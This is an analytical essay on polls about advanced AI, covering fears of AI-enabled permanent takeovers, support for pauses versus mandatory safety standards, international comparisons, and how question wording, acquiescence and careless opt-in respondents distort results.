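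The lead in 2026 could be due to chance. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, and because nearly all voters chose one of the two answers, the margin on the gap between them is about 6. The change since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance, though part of it may come from fewer people declining to choose, as the two answers added up to 93% in 2019 and 99% in 2026. The pollsters linked the shift to AI, but they asked voters to choose between Big Tech and big government, and voters may have been thinking of social media or data centres.

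This question is also a poor measure of the fear of dictatorship because a voter who feared a company and a government working together would have to pick one of them. That might be the most dangerous situation, and Forethought considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials all capable of an AI-enabled coup. The poll also found that 79% felt they controlled technology and only 20% that technology controlled them, about the same as nearly 30 years ago. But people can feel in charge of their own phones and still worry about who controls the most powerful AI.

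The closest national figure on surveillance is about privacy. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. That 50-point gap was wider than the 35-point gap for job creation. Many of these voters could have been worried about advertisers or identity thieves rather than the police.

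### People who would let AI rule

Some surveys seem to show the opposite of this fear. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 in autumn 2025. It found that 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most policy decisions, while 49% were opposed, including 35% who were strongly opposed. It also found that 36% would let an AI system determine people's rights, including rights to speech and property, and 35% would let one control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war.

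The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey. One of its directors called the results evidence of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. That seems doubtful, because someone who is tired of politicians might want AI to govern precisely so that no person has so much power. But an AI government could still lead to dictatorship if whoever trained the system kept control of it. As Rasmussen Reports describes the proposals, none specified who would build the AI, who could change its instructions or how voters could take the power back, and supporters may not have thought about any of this.

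Some of the support may also come from careless answers, a known problem among young people in opt-in panels. An earlier survey of likely voters of all ages by Rasmussen Reports and the same sponsor found that 77% would support a law to protect constitutional rights from AI. If under-40s supported the law at the same rate, at least 13% of them (77 + 36 − 100) would want both that law and an AI system with authority over people's rights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, however, describes young Americans in focus groups who were significantly concerned that AI was shifting power.

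The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them. Another 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, and 49.7% wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. 65.8% said AI should never set the rules that everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans.

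The 36.6% therefore seems to measure people's opinion of AI's competence, or of their politicians, rather than a wish to hand over power. Nearly half of the participants said that one barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Heartland's 41% might have been much smaller if the survey had offered young voters an AI that advised lawmakers or voters instead of replacing them. The comparison is only suggestive, because running a community is different from running a country. Two-thirds of the global participants were under 35, all joined through an online research platform, and the organisation does not claim that they represent their countries. The survey is still one of the few sources of evidence from outside the United States.

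About 8 in 10 Americans of all ages consider it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Enthusiasm for rule by AI therefore looks like a minority view. But the result isn't evidence that people fear dictatorship, because a dictator's obedient robot army would also be under human control. Respondents probably imagined control by many humans or by an elected government, but the pollster did not ask which humans they meant.

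### A question that would measure the fear

A pollster who wanted to fill this gap could ask:

> This question is about a possible takeover of the government of [respondent's country]. One person or a small group would hold all political power, and AI systems would do the work of soldiers, police and officials. Nobody would ever be able to remove this group or the successors it chose, whether through elections, protests, strikes or pressure from other countries. What do you think is the chance that such a takeover will happen within the next 30 years?
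>
> No chance / less than 1% / 1% to 5% / 6% to 20% / 21% to 50% / more than 50% / don't know

The description leaves out the word "dictatorship" because many people use it for politicians they dislike, so their answers might depend on who was in office. "One person or a small group" could mean a president, a general or a company executive, so respondents don't have to choose between Big Tech and big government. The phrase also excludes an AI that governs by itself, a case covered in the Heartland survey.

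The question includes the sentence about soldiers, police and officials because an ordinary coup would otherwise count. It makes the question more alarming, but without it respondents would have to guess what AI had to do with the takeover. The list of ways to remove the group is long because people often use "permanent" loosely, and some would apply it to a 40-year dictatorship. Mentioning successors makes clear that the founder's death would not end the regime.

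The question is about the respondent's own country so that people don't answer with an existing dictatorship in mind. However, this wording leaves out people who mainly fear a takeover abroad, and it would make little sense in a country that is already a dictatorship. The 30-year period applies to the start of the takeover because a permanent dictatorship has no end date.

Numbers are better here than words such as "moderate", because one person may call a chance moderate and another may call the same chance high. Most of the options are at the low end, where a verbal scale would group answers of 1% and 15% together as "unlikely". Many people are bad at judging small probabilities, so the exact percentages shouldn't be trusted much, but the pollster could ask about extinction in the same form and compare the answers. The options include "don't know" because few people are likely to have thought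 about this before.

Pollsters should then ask separately how worried people are about such a takeover, since being worried about it is not the same as thinking it likely.

The pollster should also give a random half of the sample a version without the sentence about nobody being able to remove the group. A takeover that nobody can reverse is one kind of takeover, so it can't be more likely than takeovers in general. If people took in the permanence, those who read the full version should give lower chances. Similar answers from both halves would suggest that permanence made little difference to them, and higher chances for the full version would suggest that the extra detail made the danger more vivid rather than more believable. With a random sample of 2,000 people split evenly, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points in the share who put the chance above 5% would be hard to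 attribute to luck.

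## What people want done about advanced AI

In polls taken between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, 21% to 64% of Americans supported halting the development of more powerful AI. Much of that difference comes from which other options the polls offered. Few Americans want AI companies to carry on as they are. Most want binding safety rules and slower progress, and many of them choose a halt only when the alternative would leave companies free to continue.

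The policies in these polls include continuing AI development unchanged, requiring companies to meet safety standards as they continue, and slowing, pausing or banning development. A pause is meant to end, usually once the technology has been shown to be safe, while a ban can be permanent, but pollsters use both words loosely.

### From carrying on to stopping

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Of those polled, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. CBS News reported a similar preference in its own poll that month, saying Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

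A month later, 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone could think AI is moving too fast and still oppose government action. But about 8 in 10 respondents considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, so at least about 44% (64 + 80 − 100) must have held both views.

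Most American voters already wanted AI development to slow down in 2023, before the alarming news of 2026. In a YouGov poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too quickly, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*. The two polls asked different questions, so these figures don't show a trend.

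Demand for regulation seems to have grown a little. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI in October, up 6 points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it, according to The Brighter Side News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, which describes the Annenberg survey of early 2026.

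Politico's September poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, with no option to continue more slowly. Among Americans, 48% favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The pause option mentioned both reducing risks and the view that AI is already advanced enough, while the other option was to continue for the sake of "significant benefits" (To Pontiki, *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο*, 2026, a Greek news report on the poll).

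That probably explains why support for Politico's pause was so much higher than the 30% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop. Even if all of that 30% would have chosen the pause, 18 points of its support must have come from other people, most likely those who would have preferred to slow down.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over how fast AI should develop than over whether it should have to meet safety standards. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation.

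### What people mean when they support a ban

The AI Policy Institute's survey is the best evidence on how people rank these policies, because voters had to choose between two at a time. The institute itself campaigns for regulation, and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026.

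| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The standards option would require companies to build in safeguards to stop people using their most advanced models to create biological weapons, and to stop the models evading human control. The no-regulation option would make users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The ban would cover systems more powerful than today's and last only until research proved them safe, so another pollster might have called it a pause.

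Although 63% of voters chose a ban over no regulation, only 21% chose it when standards were available. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of the sample, or two-thirds of the ban's supporters, chose the ban in the first question but not the second. Only 13% were unsure in the second question, so at least 29% of the sample must have switched from the ban to standards.

For most of these people, supporting a ban means preferring it to doing nothing. The 63% is therefore poor evidence of how they would choose between a politician who proposed a ban and a rival who proposed strict standards.

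The results should also worry opponents of regulation. If everyone who preferred either no regulation or a ban to standards ranked that option first, the remaining voters, who mostly put standards first, would favour a ban over no regulation as their second choice by 42% to 9% (17 − 8). Many of them might turn to a ban if Congress seemed unable to agree on standards.

But the wording of the choices favoured standards. The question described what the safeguards would have to prevent, which could lead people to assume they would work. Someone who thought no known safeguard could control a very powerful system would have a good reason to choose the ban. Offering no regulation as an alternative also made standards more attractive, since many people who want light regulation still want some rules. Required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by a smaller margin,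 65% to 22%.

The institute found a similar pattern for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. 57% preferred banning data centres from their area to having one with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the data centre's AI systems would be subject to safety rules and job protections, and 47% chose the data centre. The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a regulated data centre, but those figures seem to come from a choice between a regulated data centre and an unregulated one, with no option to refuse both.

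The highest figures in the survey come from statements that voters could agree or disagree with. Among those voters, 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. The second proposal is close to the ban that only 21% chose over standards. The two differ because today's AI could become more powerful without becoming smarter than humans. But voters were also not offered an alternative policy alongside the statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them.

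Other polls support the main result. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed AI development, while 9% were opposed. The institute's panel or interests are less likely to explain the high support for standards in both surveys, since Quinnipiac has no similar campaign to promote and usually calls random telephone numbers.

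The panel may still have misrepresented young people's views. The institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC survey found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned about AI's pace than people aged 60 and over. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that a December 2025 poll of voters drawn at random from a voter file also found more support for a slower pace among younger voters.

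In two polls, about six in ten respondents chose government to set standards for AI or oversee it. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. In a Fox News poll, 61% chose some part of government, but they were split between state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), so the technology industry was the most popular single choice, with 28%. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry.

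### What the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents first read brief descriptions of terms like "superhuman AI", which is roughly what others call superintelligence. The pollster states in its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), that it selected respondents at random through text messages and a panel. If the panel was opt-in, the survey did not use a probability sample.

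Of those surveyed, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For AI at the level of a human expert, 40% wanted to wait for proof and another 17% wanted it never to exist. These answers are hard to interpret because almost anyone would want a powerful technology proven safe first, and people could disagree completely about what counts as proof.

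The survey also found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards, or may have approved of anything that sounded cautious.

Only 5% wanted companies to develop advanced AI "as quickly as possible". The institute says this means only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That goes too far, because someone content with the current pace would have had little reason to choose those words. In the AP-NORC poll a year later, 35% thought the pace was about right or too slow.

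With this survey included, there are five results for a halt:

| Proposal | Survey | Support | What else people could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% | They could also support slow, regulated development |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | No regulation |
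| Pause to reduce risks | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 48% | Continuing, for significant benefits |
| Stop until someone can evaluate safety | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% | Slowing down, or two other options |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% | Mandatory standards |

Support is lowest in the last two rows, where people could choose another way of restraining AI companies. Even then, about a fifth to a third of Americans seem to prefer a halt. That is a substantial minority, but well short of the majorities that campaigners can quote.

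Anthropic's interests are more mixed. The company makes money from its AI system Claude, so it benefits if people are hopeful about AI, but its chief executive called for slower development in September 2026. It also presents itself as a careful developer, and strict rules could burden less careful rivals more. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for the company in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independence*. Despite its size, the sample has the usual weaknesses of an opt-in panel.

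Anthropic says the results show that Americans are eager for AI's benefits, fear the disruption it may bring and want accountability from the companies building it. On most questions, answers differed little by party, region or education, and people disagreed mostly in how strongly they held a view. More than 70% supported government regulation, according to a summary in TokenFeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*. Asked what would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing answers that could justify expensive obligations for itself, although holding companies liable for harm would still allow them to build whatever they liked.

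### What people hope for and what they would give up

People most often hope that AI will improve medicine. Curing disease came first in Anthropic's survey. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 24% for the effectiveness of government, 19% for the economy and 14% for household utility costs. In the Future of Life Institute survey, the most popular reasons for developing advanced AI were solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance. The most popular reasons against it all concerned human extinction, people becoming dependent and weak, or the concentration of power.

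Pollsters have asked what people would give up for safety, and most would accept slower progress. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% said companies should take the time to get AI right, and 23% preferred that they move fast and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

Competition with China divides people more, particularly when a question makes clear that their country could lose. In the Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over advancing rapidly to keep the United States ahead of countries such as China. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. Neither poll's careful option mentioned that China might get ahead as a result.

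When asked directly, almost half of Trump voters told Politico's pollster that the United States should not fall behind on AI even if keeping up meant taking risks, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Competing with China was still a fairly low priority in the AP-NORC poll. Slightly under half of adults called it extremely or very important, far fewer than said the same about human control of AI or protecting workers.

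An international agreement could reduce this trade-off, because rivals would slow down too. But American voters were almost evenly divided in May 2026, when 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting alone. The AI Policy Institute found more support for international coordination on AI standards, with 55% in favour and 26% opposed, but it was still among the least popular proposals in the survey.

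These questions rarely include a real drawback. Someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast wouldn't mind the condition "even if it slows down AI development". Pollsters could set a harder test by using the benefit people value most, for example by asking whether they would still support a pause if it delayed new cancer treatments by five years. They could also ask whether people would pay higher taxes for government inspectors, or accept smaller gains in their pension fund if shares in AI companies fell. Such questions would probably reduce support for standards less than support for a pause, because standards would allow at least some of the research to continue.

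### How other countries compare

Americans support a pause about as much as people in five other Western countries do. Politico's September 2026 poll gave the same choice to more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, with the United States at 48%, while support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%. The pollster gave a margin of error of 2.2 points for each country, which implies about 3.1 points for the difference between two countries. The 5.7-point gap between Britain and Germany is therefore probably real, but the United States is too close to both for its rank between them to mean much.

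People in several of the six countries were also more willing than Trump voters to let their country fall behind. To Pontiki reports that the most common answer in those countries was that lagging behind others would be acceptable if it meant developing AI more responsibly and safely. That may be easier to accept in countries with few leading AI companies. Europe has hardly any developers of the most advanced models, so a pause would mostly restrict American and Chinese firms.

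The evidence on standards covers more of Europe. In a 2026 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, 80% of people across the EU agreed that governments should regulate AI development carefully to ensure safety, even if this placed some constraints on developers, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. YouGov's *European political monthly where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* reports that when people in seven EU countries had to choose between regulation and development, between 55% and 73% in each country put effective regulation first.

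Many Europeans may not have firm views on these questions. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey in which 44% of people in France and 41% in Germany were neutral or undecided about the merits of AI. Yet at most about 24% of Germans (100 − 45.1 − 30.6) took no side when Politico asked about a pause. People can reasonably be neutral about AI today and still want to pause it, but some of the Germans who took a side may not have had a real opinion about a pause.

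## How question wording and sampling change the answers

In January 2023, 9% of Americans told Monmouth University's pollsters that AI would do more good than harm. In April, 48% said so when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question. Opinion can't plausibly have moved that far in three months. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine hostile machines. The two polls also used different samples and offered different sets of answers. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 19% expected equal good and harm, compared with 46% in Monmouth's. Rethink Priorities could not say why the results differed so much. Wording, sampling and answer options can also affect polls about extinction.

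### YouGov's test of its own question

YouGov's first poll on extinction, in April 2023, drew complaints that it had frightened people into their answers. The extinction question came last of three, after questions about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents supported the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The extinction question also presupposed that AI could end the human race, because it asked how concerned respondents were that this would happen without first asking whether they thought it could.

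YouGov ran another survey within days, polling 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. YouGov first asked how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within various periods from ten years to a million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then listed AI with eight other possible causes and asked how likely each was to end humanity. It asked how concerned people were about a cause only if they had not called it impossible.

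The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned about AI and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll. One in ten said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes.

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
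| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

This is good evidence that the open letter and the presupposition did not produce most of the 46%, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, because YouGov made all its changes at once and some may have cancelled out. The new survey no longer mentioned the letter before the extinction question, but it began with several questions about the end of humanity, which could also have made people gloomy. To separate these effects, YouGov would have had to give the old and new questionnaires to random halves of one sample.

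Both polls also used the same opt-in panel and the same word, "concerned", so any error from the panel or the word would appear in both.

YouGov did randomly assign people to different wordings of the question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it quoted the letter's warning, and 60% when it quoted both the letter and its critics. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between any two is more than 7 points, and the test could easily have missed a real effect of 5 points.

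Support for the version that quoted only the letter fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, a drop that is probably too big to be chance. Question order doesn't explain it well, since people in the second poll had just been thinking about extinction, which might have made them more likely to support a pause. YouGov noted that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, when the news may have been fresher in people's minds.

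### Lists that suggest a fear

Naming a cause increased the concern about human extinction that YouGov recorded. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending at all, so at least 23% of the sample (66 − 43) gave conflicting answers. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. Alternatively, some respondents may not have thought of nuclear weapons until the survey mentioned them.

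The number of causes people may choose matters even more. In spring 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI when they could rate every cause separately. In YouGov's British series, which let people choose up to three causes, about 17% chose AI or robots that year, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). When Rethink Priorities let Americans choose only the most likely cause, 4% chose AI.

Pollsters can also ask people to name dangers themselves. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* used open questions to estimate how many Americans knew of AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The estimates were 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, of 300 people. In April 2023, when 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, only about 12% seem to have thought of the idea without a prompt. The method is rough,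 according to the post, since some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously. Open questions are also expensive because the answers take longer to collect and analyse. Rethink Priorities left such a question out of its large regular survey for that reason and instead asked about 1,500 British adults in a separate survey in summer 2024.

### Rethink Priorities' attempt to replicate the result

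Rethink Priorities ran the poll that produced the 4% to test whether YouGov's findings would hold with different questions and a different sample. It recruited 2,523 US adults in April 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed its attention checks.

People on Prolific are not typical Americans, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with characteristics such as age, education, party and state. They then predicted how each type of person would answer and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of such people in the country. This method can produce accurate estimates from unrepresentative samples, but it can't correct for a characteristic missing from the model, such as an unusual interest in technology.

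Rethink Priorities thought "how concerned" was ambiguous, so it asked separately about worry and likelihood. It found that 28% worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, while 72% worried only a little or not at all. That 28% is far smaller than the share who had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, even though the worry question covered any negative effect.

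In Rethink Priorities' survey, 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". YouGov, which set no deadline, had found that 44% considered extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. The deadline probably accounts for much of the difference. The answer scale may too, because Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely", which some of YouGov's "somewhat likely" group might have chosen.

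People might hide such a belief for fear of seeming unhinged, so the researchers also asked respondents to guess what share of Americans held it. For the 10-year question, the median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, both above the 9% who said they held the belief themselves. Some respondents may have concealed their own view, but they could just as well have overestimated how many others were afraid.

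Support for a pause held up fairly well under less favourable wording. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas YouGov had said that more than 1,000 had signed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support, though the neutral answer option, which 20% chose, could also have drawn people from both sides.

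A question that allows only one answer can make concern about a risk look smaller simply because people worry more about another. When people had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose AI (6% and 3%), apparently because so many Democrats chose climate change.

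All these figures describe spring 2023 and should not be quoted as current opinion. Rethink Priorities warned at the time that news coverage could change the results substantially. The comparison with YouGov is still useful. Both polls found concern about AI and support for a pause, but the share of people who expected extinction depended heavily on the question.

### Asking for a percentage

Most people have little practice with small probabilities, so a numerical estimate may be less exact than it looks next to an answer like "somewhat likely". In other work by Rethink Priorities, Americans estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A headline citing the most common answer would make Americans seem much less worried than one citing the median.

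Some of the high estimates may not be estimates at all. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious number of answers at exactly 50%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute this to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean that they don't know. Suppose 80 people put the chance of extinction at 1%, and 20 who have no idea say 50%. The mean is

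(80 × 1 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 10.8%

although nobody in the group believes anything like that. The median would still be 1%, which is one reason to prefer it, but it too would rise if enough people answered 50%.

In the 1999 experiments, the cluster of answers at 50% disappeared when people marked their answer on a printed scale instead of writing in a number. *Measuring subjective probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) also reports fewer fifty-fifty answers with visual scales. A pollster asking about extinction should therefore show people a scale or a set of ranges.

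People also round to the percentages they see in daily life, which mostly lie between 1 and 99, so someone who considers extinction almost impossible is likely to write 1%, 10,000 times as high as one in a million. In one survey, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. When researchers later showed people from the same sample examples of very small probabilities and asked for odds of the form "1 in n", their estimates of extinction were about a million times lower. The percentage format had inflated the earlier answers, but the examples may also have lowered the later ones. If a change of format can shift answers this much, neither set of answers is good evidence of what the graduates believed, although a pollster could still use one format to compare groups or years.

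*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers one of three questions, each about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers cover both outcomes, so quoting them as the chance of extinction alone misrepresents what the researchers were asked.

### Agreement and missing "don't know" options

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree or say yes whatever the question. People do it when they are confused or have no opinion, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Researchers can measure it by giving half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with the statement would equal the share rejecting its opposite.

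*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports an experiment on people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Some respondents were asked whether they agreed with a true or false claim about US politics, and others whether they agreed with its opposite. In August 2025, measured belief in the original claim averaged about 12 points higher with the original wording than with the reversed wording among respondents from a large online marketplace, and 5 points higher on a higher-quality panel. If the tendency to agree is equally strong for both wordings, the original wording overstates belief by about half that gap, or roughly 6 points in the marketplace. A pollster could run the same check on AI by asking some people whether they agree that AI will probably wipe out humanity, and others whether they agree that it probably won't.

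An effect of that size is much too small to explain the gap between the 82% of voters who agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement against building uncontrollable AI and the 21% who preferred a ban to safety standards.

YouGov's list of nine causes gives a rough check on its own 46%. One in ten respondents were concerned about every cause, including alien invasion. If all of them were agreeing automatically, removing them would leave

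(46 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 40%

of the rest concerned about AI. This is a crude correction, because some people really do fear everything on the list, and others may agree automatically most of the time but not always. Still, most of the concern remains.

Leaving out a "don't know" option distorts results in a similar way, since people without an opinion have to pick a side or skip the question. *Measurement Gap* cites an analysis of 180 media polls, fewer than 9% of which offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure". Those polls tested political knowledge, but people have at least as much reason to be unsure about human extinction. Even when YouGov asked only about the next decade, 16% weren't sure how likely the human race was to end. Suppose 25% of people expect a catastrophe, 55% don't and 20% have no idea. If a poll had no "don't know" option and the undecided split evenly, it would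 report that 35% expect one.

### People who answer without reading

Opt-in panels also attract people who sign up for the rewards and click through as fast as they can. In its 2021 comparison of survey samples, Pew Research Center found that an average of 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, which almost nobody could do truthfully. The share was 15% among those who said they were under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic. It was 1% or 2% in the probability panels. Pew runs a probability panel, so it has an interest in this result, but its test is simple and it has found the same pattern repeatedly.

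The effect on a poll depends on how common the true answer is. If c is the share of careless respondents, q the share of them who say yes, and p the true share among everyone else, then

observed = (1 − c)p + cq

If 8% of respondents answer carelessly and half of them say yes, a true 2% appears as about 6% (0.92 × 2 + 0.08 × 50 = 5.84), nearly triple the real figure, while a true 20% appears as about 22%. The real share of careless respondents who say yes is probably higher than half, because Pew Research Center found in 2020 that bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers rather than random ones.

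Careless answers in opt-in surveys can greatly inflate estimates of how many people hold a rare view. In December 2023, an opt-in survey reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked a probability sample the same question a month later, and 3% agreed. If 3% is the true share, the formula implies that at least 17.5% of the respondents who said they were under 30 in the first survey answered carelessly, even if every careless respondent agreed with the statement. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

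Pollsters try to remove bogus respondents, with mixed success. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. The survey included trap questions, and 18% of respondents failed at least one. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they had used a social network that Pew had invented.

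Careless respondents also tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list. Across 13 questions, an answer gained an average of 7 points when it came first rather than last, and 11 points among under-30s. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the overall effect to 3 points. A pollster who always lists "very concerned" first may be exaggerating fear of AI, and can prevent this by reversing the order for half of the sample.

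Matching respondents to voter records, another common check, made the data worse. It removed many honest people who had declined to give a name and address, and kept some careless ones. Even successful screening can make an estimate less accurate. Before screening, Mercer found Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in reported votes, close to the true result. Removing the people who failed a trap question put Harris ahead by 3 points. The sample had too many Harris supporters, and bogus respondents had offset this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump.

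AI may increase this kind of fraud. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), Courtney Kennedy imagines someone running five automated accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day for a dollar each, which would earn $30,000 a month. The problem also affects countries outside the United States. In *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, Meneses treats the withdrawal of a well-publicised survey on rising church attendance in Britain as a warning to the polling industry.

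Kennedy also says that opt-in polls can give much the same results as probability polls when they measure all adults' opinion on a general topic. The formula suggests that fear of extinction is often common enough for this to apply. Even if 8% of YouGov's respondents were careless and all of them said they were concerned, the true figure for concern would be 41% rather than 46%. The same assumption would cut the 17% who called AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain" in September 2026 to about 10%, which makes that figure much more suspect.

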